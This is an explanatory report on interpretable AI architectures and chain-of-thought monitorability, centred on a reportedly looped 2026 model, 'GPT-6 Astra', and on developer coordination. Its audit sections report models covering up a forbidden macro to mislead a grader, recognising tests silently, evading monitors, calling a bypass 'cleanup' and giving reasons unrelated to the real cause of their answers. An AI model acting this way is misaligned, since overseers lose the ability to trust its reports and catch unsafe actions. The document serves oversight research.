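Developers have given up little to keep reasoning readable, because writing out their reasoning makes models better at hard problems. Modular construction and interpretable internals have no such advantage, so developers who want them have to give something up. These designs need anywhere from a few per cent more computing to a thousand times more, and those that need less generally reveal less about how the model works.

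### Networks with few connections

Ordinary networks are hard to interpret partly because their neurons rarely stand for one thing. The same neuron might respond to legal language, the colour blue and closing brackets. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tried to prevent this by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. They trained small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so the network could not easily spread a concept across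 many neurons.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could without hurting performance, then counted the connections in the remaining circuit. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit from an intact network badly damaged its performance on the task, which suggests that the network relies on it.

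The quotation-mark circuit needs nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark and another registers whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Understanding a circuit this well also lets people predict mistakes. In one model, the circuit for nested lists averages its signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, so the researchers expected long lists to dilute the signal. Long lists did cause the model to make mistakes, and dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

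This clarity is extremely expensive. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Part of the problem is the hardware lottery, because chips multiply full matrices much faster than scattered weights. But Gao and colleagues don't expect better software to close the gap, and they found it hard to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. If frontier computing grows fivefold a year, a hundredfold penalty puts a developer

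log 100 / log 5 ≈ 2.9 years

behind its competitors, and a thousandfold penalty puts it 4.3 years behind. Few companies could accept that, even before counting the cost of running the model.

Anthropic had tried a gentler change in 2022. Its softmax linear units altered the function that each neuron applies, so that strongly active neurons suppress weakly active ones. This let people make sense of more neurons, with little loss of performance. However, the researchers suspected that the change had made other concepts even harder to find, so the network as a whole may not have become easier to understand.

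Weight-sparse models may be more useful as tools for studying ordinary dense ones. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translators between their layers. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other mark. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds explanations for many single weights, far more than in dense models. These experiments also used small models.

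### A language model built on named concepts

The knee X-ray network described earlier has to score named findings before it makes a diagnosis. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026) announced a language model with 8 billion weights that applies a similar idea to text. Since nobody had a list of concepts for general text, the company compiled more than 33,000 concepts and used software to label over a trillion tokens with them.

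Just before Steerling chooses a token, it splits its internal list of numbers, *h*, into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *r*.

Here *k* comes from the named concepts, *u* from unnamed concepts that the model discovers during training, and *r* is whatever is left over. The score for each possible token *y* is a weighted sum of these numbers, so it splits in the same way:

score(*y*) = *k*·*w*ᵧ + *u*·*w*ᵧ + *r*·*w*ᵧ,

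where *w*ᵧ is the list of weights for that token. An overseer can see exactly how much each concept contributed to a word, and can strengthen or weaken a concept without retraining the model.

The reported penalty for building in interpretability is small. In Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, a later technical report, Steerling scores within about 10% of the average of open models of similar size that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. The concept layer makes up about 4% of the weights and would make up less than 1% of a frontier model. Guide Labs also trained smaller models with and without the layer, and concluded that its penalty is small and doesn't grow with scale.

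These results come from the company that makes the model, and the comparison with other companies' models doesn't separate the effect of the concepts from differences in data and training. Steerling is also far from the frontier. Guide Labs trained it on 1.35 trillion tokens, about a twentieth as many as MiniMax's M2, and the report doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Even at this scale, Steerling's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by about a quarter from its peak during pretraining. Guide Labs blamed a training schedule that had looked slightly better than the alternative in a smaller trial.

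It is also unclear how much the concepts explain. By Guide Labs' measure, they account for about 88% of the token scores, but this includes the unnamed concepts, which outnumber the named ones three to one. Suppose the named concepts contribute 3 points to a token's score, the unnamed ones 5.8 and the remainder 1.2. The concepts would then account for 88% of the score, but the named ones for only 30%. Guide Labs could have removed the remainder, but kept it because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

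Another limitation is that the concept layer comes at the end of the network, after an ordinary transformer has worked out which concepts to activate. If Steerling recommends a drug, an overseer might see that the concept "medical advice" raised the probability of the drug's name, but not why the model preferred that drug. A commenter in a forum thread on *Steerling-8B* worried that training a model to match concept labels could make it look interpretable even if those concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. This is too strong as a claim about the output, since the split shows that the concepts do affect each word, but it is a fair objection to treating them as an account of the model's reasoning.

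### Bounded services or one general agent

Modularity can apply to whole systems. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could take the form of many services with bounded tasks instead of one general agent. To design a bridge, one service might propose plans, another might test them for weaknesses, and a third might estimate their cost. People would then choose among the results. Each service would have only the information and time its task required. No service would need long-term goals of its own, and auditors could examine everything that passes between them.

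The usual reply draws on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. He observed that in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had repeatedly built their own understanding into their programs, and general methods that used more computing had then overtaken them. Dividing a system into services also builds in human understanding, in this case of how to split up a task. End-to-end training lets a network find a better division or do without one, and it keeps information that a fixed interface would discard. If each of five services in a row lost 3% of the needed information it received, about 86% (0.97⁵) would remain after the last.

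Sutton's examples are clearer evidence against hand-built knowledge than against modules, since a developer can also train each service with a general method. Developers have adopted only part of Drexler's vision. The separate calls in their agents usually go to the same general model, so each supposedly narrow service still has all of that model's abilities. Making a service narrow would require changing the network itself.

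### Confining an ability to part of a network

*Gradient Routing* (2024) presents a way to control where in a network the model learns each thing. A developer labels some of the training data, for instance everything about virology, and assigns it to a region of the network. The model still uses the whole network to predict the next token, but the software then multiplies the correction passing along each connection by a number α that depends on the data. In simplified form, each weight changes by

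Δ*w* = −η · α · ∂*L*/∂*w*,

where *L* is the error and η sets the size of the step. For virology text, α is 1 inside the chosen region and 0 elsewhere, so only that region learns from it. If this works, a developer can delete the region to remove the ability, or watch it to see when the model uses the ability.

The overhead seems modest. *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* cites about 6% for a related method, selective gradient masking. If that means 6% more computing, a developer would fall only about two weeks behind, assuming computing grows fivefold a year. But the successful demonstrations used small models, and someone has to decide in advance which abilities are worth separating.

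Ordinary mixture-of-experts models don't reliably provide this separation, even though they send each token to only a few of many sub-networks. Their routers learn whatever division makes predictions more accurate, and developers usually also train them to spread tokens evenly. The resulting experts often specialise in surface features of tokens instead of subjects or skills. Each token also passes through many experts. In a model with 60 layers and 8 active experts per layer, it uses 480, all of which read from and add to the same running list of numbers. An auditor therefore can't examine one expert and conclude that it contains the model's knowledge of virology, or remove it and expect that knowledge to disappear. Routing can still carry some information, and researchers have used it to detect harmful behaviour in these models.

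### A proposal for monitored compartments

Jake Watts and Joel Sokol of the Georgia Institute of Technology proposed a more deliberate division in November 2026, in *Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world*. Their design has four main components:

- A general section called the commander reads the text and plans. Some of its experts have labels such as deception, long-term planning or avoiding detection.
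- A router sends each token to a generalist module or to specialist modules for dangerous subjects, such as virology and hacking.
- A second general section, the interpreter, turns the results into output.
- A monitor records which labelled parts the model uses.

The monitor looks especially for suspicious combinations of modules. A student's homework might activate the virology module and a novelist's plot might activate the deception modules, but a task that repeatedly activates both would be more suspicious. The monitor could then flag the task for human review, block some of the model's tools, or switch off the virology module. Checking which modules the router activates takes almost no computation, while Watts and Sokol note that having another language model read the chain of thought can add 20% to the cost of running a model.

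To create the compartments, developers would label training data by subject, then either use gradient routing or freeze the rest of the network while each specialist learns. They would have to keep doing this during reinforcement learning. Watts and Sokol warn against penalising a model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, because this carries the same risk as training against a chain of thought.

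Watts and Sokol haven't run any experiments on the design. They acknowledge that dangerous knowledge may leak into the shared sections, where the model could use it without activating the flagged module. A model could also combine harmless abilities, such as general chemistry and planning, into a dangerous one, and reinforcement learning could move skills out of their compartments. The commander makes these problems worse because it needs to be capable for the model to compete, but the more capable it is, the less the model needs the specialists.

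They propose a good test of whether compartments would last. Researchers would penalise a small model for using a labelled expert and see whether the skill weakens or moves to another part of the model. They also suggest comparing the model with an ordinary mixture of experts, and hope the performance gap will be less than 10%.

Compartments are an unusually good example of why developers should choose early, because they work best if developers build them in from the start of pretraining. Watts and Sokol think developers might be able to add them to an existing model, but expect weaker separation. A company that wants compartments in its next model would therefore have to start testing them before training it.

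### Reading a network after training

Good enough post-hoc methods would make modular and interpretable-by-design models unnecessary. These methods don't change the model, so they don't reduce its performance, and developers can use them regardless of what their competitors do. One recent method makes some progress towards this goal.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained language models at Anthropic to describe other models' internal states. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token. A verbaliser, *V*, turns the activation *h* into a few short paragraphs. A reconstructor, *R*, sees only those paragraphs and tries to recover the original numbers. Training reduces the average of

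‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²,

the squared distance between the original and the reconstruction. Both parts start as copies of the model under study. The researchers first train them on summaries of text, because without this step the verbaliser produces nonsense. The finished explanations let the reconstructor recover 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

Anthropic has used this method to audit its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. Russian appeared in the explanations long before the answer began, which led engineers to faulty training data that paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In another case, Claude Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its program claiming it hadn't used one. The explanations described the line as a way to mislead a grader, although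 the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

The method also gives evidence about whether models recognise tests. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs that the model suspected a test on 26% of the problems in one coding benchmark and in 16% of trials of a test for destructive actions, against less than 1% of real conversations. In the destructive-actions test, the model never said that it had this suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to make them more realistic. In each evaluation, the signs became rarer or stayed equally common, as we would expect if the method detects real suspicion.

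In a harder trial, an AI auditor had to find out why a deliberately corrupted model behaved oddly, without seeing the data used to corrupt it. It succeeded in less than 3% of attempts with other tools and 12% to 15% with these explanations, which is a large improvement but still a low success rate.

### How far people can check the explanations

An explanation can lead to a good reconstruction and still contain falsehoods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the verbaliser often invented details, such as the name of a historical source that the text never mentioned. They recommend looking for themes that recur across several tokens and confirming them by other means. People can check claims about the text by reading it, but they have no similar record to check claims about a model's intentions against.

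The reconstructor is poor at detecting false claims in explanations. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an experiment with 40 activations and their explanations. A stand-in for the reconstructor matched an explanation to the right activation 95% of the time, and did just as well after the researchers falsified one claim in the explanation. The false claim increased the reconstruction error by only 0.06 degrees, while substituting another activation's explanation increased it by 23.86 degrees. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, conclude that the method rewards text that is sufficient to identify an activation, whether or not the text describes it accurately.

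Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat with more training. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), however, found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that unsupported details increased with more training under the standard method in three model families. A different training signal, which rewards explanations for distinguishing between whole distributions of possible activations, limited the increase without making the explanations less informative.

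Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, reduced false claims in the explanations by having another model reward true statements and penalise false ones during a short final stage of training. When they did this throughout training, the explanations became vague. They also found that every auditing score rose early in training, but some later fell even as reconstruction continued to improve. Developers therefore can't judge these tools by their reconstruction score, which is what the tools are trained to improve.

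One of their results shows that the method can reveal something new. Qwen3-8B was better at identifying the native language of an essay's author when it read explanations of its own activations than when it read the essay. But they also cite an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which these explanations didn't help predict whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. This is a serious limitation because overseers often want to know what a model would do in slightly different circumstances.

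Using the method also takes a lot of compute, although training it takes comparatively little. For a Google model with 27 billion weights, the main training stage took 576 chip-hours (1.5 days on 16 chips), whereas Guide Labs spent about 161,000 chip-hours, on older chips, pretraining Steerling, a model less than a third of the size. But the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced the output by averaging neighbouring activations. Averaging 64 at a time would reduce it to about 8 tokens for each token read. Averaging helped to reveal fabrications that extended over a passage, but hid information that appeared at only one point.

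### Whether developers have a real choice

No design with interpretable internals is currently competitive for a frontier model. Weight-sparse networks are too inefficient, and it is unclear whether further research can change that. Steerling comes closest on performance, but it makes only the last step of its computation clear, and nobody has shown that the approach still works under frontier training. Gradient routing has low enough overhead to adopt if the 6% figure holds for large models, but it would show only which subjects a model draws on, not the model's goals.

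Developers can still choose whether to fund larger tests of these designs. The value of those tests depends partly on how good post-hoc tools become. In the earlier example, keeping an inspectable design was worth 30 when returning to it later was too expensive. If post-hoc tools can provide a fraction *s* of that benefit for any design, keeping the inspectable one is worth only 30(1 − *s*).

If the safety tax is 10, an inspectable design is worthwhile as long as these tools provide less than two thirds of the benefit. Tools that usually find the right theme but can't confirm a particular claim probably provide less than that for the most dangerous behaviour, where one false or missing detail may matter most.

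Post-hoc tools may also depend on design choices. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model it explains and relies on that model's ability to describe its own internal states. The model may be unable to describe some information, such as the trigger of a backdoor that other methods can detect. The verbaliser might work less well if developers built models that relied less on human language, though nobody has tested this.

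Developers could instead train a model so that later tools can read it more reliably. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) proposes training a model to make explanations of its activations easier to verify, and measures the performance penalty as any resulting loss in the model's ability to predict text. This is a much smaller change than building a fully interpretable network, so frontier developers may be more willing to try it.

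## What deployed frontier models show: GPT-6 Astra and its predecessors

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, two years after its o1 model made long written reasoning standard. Astra is the best test so far of whether a leading developer will keep its models' reasoning readable when another design might perform better. Its reasoning is clearly harder to monitor than its predecessors', but whether a new architecture is responsible is much less clear.

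### Before Astra

A model that can solve a problem silently doesn't need to write its reasoning down. To measure this ability, researchers take problems with known human solving times and make the model answer at once. Its no-CoT time horizon is the length of problem, in human working time, that it gets right half the time. A typical way to estimate the horizon is to fit the curve

*P* = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

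where *P* is the model's chance of solving a problem that takes a person *t* minutes, *h* is the horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as problems get longer. As Watts and Sokol noted, models' ability without a chain of thought grew for years at about half the rate of their ability with one. Hard problems therefore stayed in the text.

Overseers also want to know whether a model can choose what its written reasoning reveals. Researchers measure this with the chain-of-thought controllability test described earlier, which checks whether models follow instructions about their reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported very low success rates. For reasoning 10,000 characters long, GPT-5.2 Thinking succeeded 0.2% of the time and GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3%, according to The Decoder. In one test, GPT-5.2 was told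 to avoid the word "XOR" but used it, remarked on its mistake, and then used it four more times.

### The architecture report and OpenAI's reply

On 1 September 2026, The Information cited an unnamed person with knowledge of Astra's development in reporting that the model uses recurrent depth, which would make it a looped transformer. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, as saying that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". It also says that Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project responded with a string of expletives.

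Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company cares deeply about monitoring chains of thought and that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. He didn't deny that the model loops. When Hashim asked for more detail, OpenAI referred him back to Pachocki's post. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, the company had also promised, on the day of the original report, to deploy Astra with additional chain-of-thought monitoring.

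The two sides had recently agreed on the goal. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that people on both sides of the argument had written the 2025 warning about monitorability together. Korbak and colleagues, who included Pachocki, Greenblatt and Kokotajlo, recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. In 2026 they disagreed about how much extra depth a developer could safely add.

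Pachocki's figure is more reassuring than it may sound because, if he is right, Astra is no deeper than we would expect an ordinary transformer to be by now. GPT-4 came out three and a half years before Astra, and on Sheffield and colleagues' assumptions, ordinary scaling doubles depth in about that time. However, he compared Astra with GPT-4 and not with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July. If Sol is shallower than GPT-4, Astra could be more than twice as deep as its immediate predecessor.

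### What the tests found

Two days after the report, OpenAI released the model and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. The card includes results from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tested Astra independently.

| Measurement | GPT-5.5 Thinking | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controllability, for reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 1.7% | 16.1% | 60.9% |
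| Controllability (AISI) | Not given | 48% | 93% |
| No-CoT time horizon in maths (AISI) | Not given | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

OpenAI and AISI both found a large increase in controllability from Sol to Astra. Their percentages differ so much that only comparisons within a row mean much. The March figures aren't comparable either, because longer reasoning is harder to control.

Some of this control may simply reflect Astra's ability to answer without reasoning in text. In one example, OpenAI asked models which official was known as the "masked man on the white horse" and told them to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk and then answered correctly. It could write about anything because it didn't need the text to work out the answer. OpenAI found that controllability increased along with what models could do without written reasoning.

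The time horizon rose about 8.6-fold, or a little over three doublings, between models released about two months apart. With β = 1 in the formula above, Sol would solve about 10% of the problems that take a person 31 minutes, and Astra would solve half of them. AISI warned that Astra's training data may have included some of the competition problems, which would inflate its score. But OpenAI's tests also found that Astra could do far more without reasoning than earlier models, including on tasks that require an immediate number, where the model can't write out its working in the answer.

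OpenAI measured monitorability by having a second model read Astra's chain of thought and answer a question about what Astra had done. The score is the share of real cases this monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

Astra scored lower than Sol on monitorability at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because it wrote less and sometimes wrote nothing. On several tasks, including programming problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the gap largely closed when the two models' chains of thought were similarly long. A developer could therefore recover much of the lost monitorability by having Astra reason at greater length.

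Longer reasoning wasn't enough, though, on two tasks, one involving destructive actions and the other health questions that included a patient's opinion. A change to the prompt affected Astra's answers, but Astra justified them in its reasoning on grounds that looked independent of the change. Astra also sometimes described a workaround for a programming constraint as ordinary code cleanup, whereas Sol more openly called it a bypass. OpenAI doesn't think this wording is necessarily deliberate concealment.

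Astra still needs to write out its reasoning when a problem is hard enough. OpenAI asked it to work on software while covertly solving maths problems that normally took it between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens. It could solve some of them, but a monitor looking for irrelevant maths always detected this. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. AISI found Astra's reasoning generally understandable, though it was more compressed than that of earlier models and contained more unclear phrases. AISI also had preliminary evidence that the reasoning becomes less legible in later turns of long tasks.

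### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI's next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in November 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the main findings of its system card on his blog, thezvi. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested. When testers told the models to evade monitors, GPT-6 Astra evaded them more often than Sol, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so more often still in some tests. Monitors that also had access to the models' actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has no plan to reverse the trend, and he expects that chain-of-thought monitoring will soon be of little value where it matters most.

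The same release shows why a developer might accept shorter reasoning. In OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company advertises better results with fewer output tokens, which normally include the chain of thought. On its test of long professional tasks, GPT-6.2 Astra used 22% fewer of them than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI also lowered the price from $50 to $40 per million. A job that once used a million output tokens would then cost

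0.78 × $40 = $31.20

instead of $50, a saving of 38%. Some of the tokens saved may come from shorter answers, which cost overseers nothing. But customers who pay by the token will usually prefer a model that writes less, and few of them will notice that it also gives a monitor less to read.

### Capability, training or architecture

Astra was more capable than Sol, was trained differently, and reportedly had a new architecture. Any of these could have made its reasoning harder to monitor, and a comparison of two finished models can't separate their effects.

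When OpenAI released Astra, it said it was quite confident that the architecture hadn't caused the increase in controllability, and fairly confident that no grader had put significant direct pressure on the chain of thought. But it found that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, whereas in earlier research reinforcement learning had lowered it. Something in the training or the starting model had evidently changed.

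This statement ruled out the architecture only as an explanation for controllability. It left open whether looping helped Astra reason silently. In November, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki et al., 2026) reported that some architectural changes do improve reasoning without a chain of thought, as does lower perplexity, meaning less uncertainty about the next token. The paper also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

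Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. They also call silent ability and controllability imperfect proxies for monitorability. Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors.

Better evidence would come from changing one thing at a time:

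| Possible cause | Expected result | Useful experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Greater capability | Models that predict text equally well have similar no-CoT horizons, whatever their architecture | Compare horizons and perplexity across many looped and ordinary models |
| Architecture | A looped model has a longer horizon even before reinforcement learning | Train looped and ordinary models on the same data with equal computing |
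| Training | The horizon or controllability changes mainly during reinforcement learning | Test copies saved during training, then repeat the training with different rewards or data |

The effects of capability and architecture are hard to separate because looping can make a model better at predicting text. Suppose an ordinary model has a time horizon of 10 minutes and a looped model trained with the same amount of compute has one of 20. If a larger ordinary model predicts text as well as the looped one and has a horizon of 16 minutes, then 6 of the looped model's 10 extra minutes come from better prediction and 4 from something specific to looping. Comparing only models with equal perplexity would leave out the 6 minutes that looping adds by improving prediction.

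OpenAI could run most of these experiments on its saved models, and outsiders could run smaller versions on open ones. The results matter because each cause has a different remedy. A developer can remove a loop from its next model or repeat a stage of training. But if greater capability is the main cause, keeping an ordinary transformer would only have delayed the problem.

### How alarming is a modest loop?

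In a September 2026 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander explains the argument that a modest loop shouldn't cause alarm, since it adds no more depth than extra layers would and nobody objected when developers added layers in the ordinary way. He imagines a harmful plan that takes 1,000 layers of thinking. A model that has to write something every 100 layers would leave about ten notes while forming the plan. Doubling its depth would cut this to about five, which leaves a monitor with less evidence but still much more than if there were no notes.

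Alexander also explains why developers don't loop a model a thousand times. Each loop reuses the same knowledge, so it helps less than a new layer would, and it uses computing that could have gone toward writing more tokens. With a fixed computing budget, a model that runs all its layers twice for every token can write only half as many tokens. Even a modest loop can therefore shorten the chain of thought, because the developer may choose to use the budget for depth instead.

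Greenblatt was worried mainly about what might come next. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* reports that he fears developers will scale up the approach until models do all or nearly all of their reasoning internally. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research's chief executive, warned that OpenAI could greatly increase looping and eliminate monitorability. Hashim reports that some people also object to any such step, because they want a norm that companies never give up monitorability for performance. Alexander's comparison with extra layers doesn't answer this concern, because a norm against any loss of monitorability is easier to enforce than one that allows a little, even if the first loss does no harm.

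Others think that chains of thought were never going to be dependable for long. Korbak and colleagues had called the opportunity to monitor them fragile from the start. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Pachocki himself as writing that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing". At the launch, he told reporters that as models become more capable, it gets harder to understand exactly what they can do (Bensinger, 2026, *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*). On this view, people overreacted to the loop, since monitoring would have weakened anyway.

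The measurements support this view more than they support the claim that Astra's architecture was a disaster. A depth close to the ordinary trend seems unlikely to explain an eightfold jump in silent ability by itself, though nobody has a reliable formula linking the two. But gradual loss is also a reason to avoid adding to it. If greater capability already reduces how much models need to write, adding loops will use up the remaining margin sooner.

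### What Astra implies about lock-in

If the report is right, readable reasoning had been standard for less than two years when a leading developer loosened the architectural limit that helps protect it. OpenAI had unusually strong reasons to keep that limit. It relied on chain-of-thought monitoring to supervise its own agents, and *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Pachocki said the company was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable.

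By the earlier rule, a developer leaves a design when the gain exceeds the switching cost plus the value it puts on inspection. Looping probably has a low switching cost, and a developer that uses only a little of it gives up only part of the value of inspection. The rule can therefore favor small steps toward latent reasoning even when it would not favor a wholesale move. A series of small steps could still end in wholesale latent reasoning, without any single decision that looks like abandoning readable reasoning.

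Astra is even stronger evidence against another premise of the case for choosing early, that keeping a design preserves its safety property. Astra still reasons in text, mostly in recognisable English, and still has to do so for long problems, but a monitor can learn less from its text than from Sol's. If training and greater capability, rather than a change of architecture, caused most of that decline, locking in the transformer wouldn't have prevented it.

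The part of the design that improves performance has lasted. OpenAI kept long written reasoning for hard problems, where it still helps, and its models write less on problems they can solve without it. Sceptics of lock-in would predict this pattern. It also suggests that overseers can expect to keep some readable reasoning as long as text remains the best way to solve the hardest problems.

### Whether others have followed

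*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and Alexander co-wrote, imagined a more drastic change, in which latent reasoning replaces written notes and lets models think dangerous thoughts undetected. Critics said that such "neuralese recurrence" was hypothetical. The report about Astra suggests the scenario was right about the direction, since a developer may have used recurrence to improve performance. But a model that loops a limited number of times and then writes a token hasn't replaced its written notes with latent reasoning.

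According to Mynet, which relays a TechCrunch article citing The Information, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed looping, but this is weak evidence that either has adopted it. Competitors could also use looping without announcing it, just as OpenAI hasn't confirmed that Astra does. If looping spreads as fast as earlier design changes, which took 5 to 20 months, other developers would adopt it between February 2027 and May 2028.

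### Recovering lost monitorability

Developers may be able to undo some of the damage with further training. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model when its chain of thought is informative about its own output. They measure this with mutual information,

*I*(*C*; *Y*) = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *C*),

where *C* is the chain of thought, *Y* the output, and *H* the uncertainty about the output before and after someone reads the reasoning. If a model refuses half of a set of requests, a reader starts with one bit of uncertainty about each. If the reasoning lets them predict refusals with 90% confidence, about 0.47 bits remain, so the reasoning has supplied about 0.53.

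The method improved monitorability in all three models tested. Their reasoning had become less monitorable, one through compression, one through training against a monitor, and one through fine-tuning on synthetic documents. The method doesn't use a monitor's verdict as a reward, so it avoids directly teaching the model to get favorable verdicts. It also made monitors better at predicting unsafe responses from models with undamaged reasoning.

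This is encouraging for the part of Astra's decline that came from training. But a chain of thought that only stated the answer would also have high mutual information with it, so a developer would have to check that the text had become more informative about the model's reasons too. Such training also wouldn't remove a model's ability to solve a half-hour problem silently. The model might write more because it had learned to, but overseers could no longer count on it needing to write to solve the problem.

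## Commitments and disclosure rules to preserve readable reasoning

A developer that values readable reasoning may still give it up if it expects its competitors to do so first. OpenAI released Astra while reporting that the model was harder to monitor. Constantin reports that OpenAI's chief scientist has warned against a race toward models that can't be monitored. If the problem is a race, developers might be able to preserve readable reasoning together even though none would do so alone.

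### A game between two developers

Suppose that developers A and B each decide whether to keep readable reasoning or leave it for a latent design that performs better. These payoffs are made up, with A's first in each pair:

| | B keeps | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
| A leaves | 12, 4 | 7, 7 |

Both developers would rather get 10 each than 7. But if B keeps, A gets 12 by leaving and 10 by keeping, and if B leaves, A gets 7 by leaving and 4 by keeping. Leaving is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both leave and get 7. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A bare promise doesn't help, because each developer still gains by breaking it.

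Now suppose that leaving costs a developer an extra *x*. This could be a fine, lost customers, or the private value it puts on inspecting its own models, which was *V* in the single developer's decision. A developer gains 2 by leaving alone and 3 by following a rival that has already left, so the outcome depends on *x*:

- If *x* is below 2, both still leave.
- If *x* is between 2 and 3, each developer wants to do whatever the other does.
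- If *x* is above 3, both keep readable reasoning.

In the middle range, a developer's choice depends on the probability *q* that it gives to its rival keeping. Compared with leaving, keeping gains it *x* − 2 if the rival keeps and loses it 3 − *x* if the rival leaves, so it should keep when

*q* > 3 − *x*.

A developer has to be more than 50% confident in its rival when *x* = 2.5, and more than 90% confident when *x* = 2.1. A verified commitment can therefore save readable reasoning when developers already have some reason to keep it, but has no effect when *x* is below 2.

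A penalty also has to be likely to apply. If outsiders detect only one in four secret departures, a fine has to be 12 to deter as well as a fine of 3 that is sure to apply.

Because developers keep releasing new models, they could also punish each other for abandoning readable reasoning. Suppose each keeps its reasoning readable until it catches the other breaking the agreement, then abandons it permanently. A developer that cheats gets 12 per generation of models until its rival notices, and 7 afterwards. If δ is the value a developer puts on the next generation's payoff relative to this one's, and the rival takes *k* generations to notice, the cheat's average discounted payoff is 12 − 5δ^*k*. Cheating is not worthwhile as long as δ^*k* is at least 0.4. With δ = 0.8, the agreement survives if rivals notice within four generations. With δ = 0.6, they have to notice within one. A developer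 that expects the next model to decide the race has a very low δ, and below 0.4, checking can't sustain the agreement because cheating is worthwhile even if the rival notices within one generation.

### What a rule would measure

Overseers rely on more than written reasoning. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) draws on 25 expert interviews to examine five sources of evidence about AI systems: behaviour, chains of thought, internal activations, memory architectures and training for honesty. It concludes that oversight largely works today, but identifies more than twenty ways it could get worse. A longer summary of the report, also titled *Loss of oversight*, calls the chain of thought the most informative current signal for monitoring. That is a good reason to protect it first, but a developer could keep its models' chains of thought readable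 and still give them a memory that nobody can read.

Three nonbinding proposals from 2026 are more specific about what developers should do: the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading developers; Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability*; and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*.

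| Proposal | Who would act | What they would measure | Who would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, January | Frontier developers | How clear, coherent and faithful the reasoning is | The developers, who would publish their results |
| Redwood Research, September | AI companies, for internal models as well as released ones | Opaque serial depth and monitorability | Third-party evaluators |
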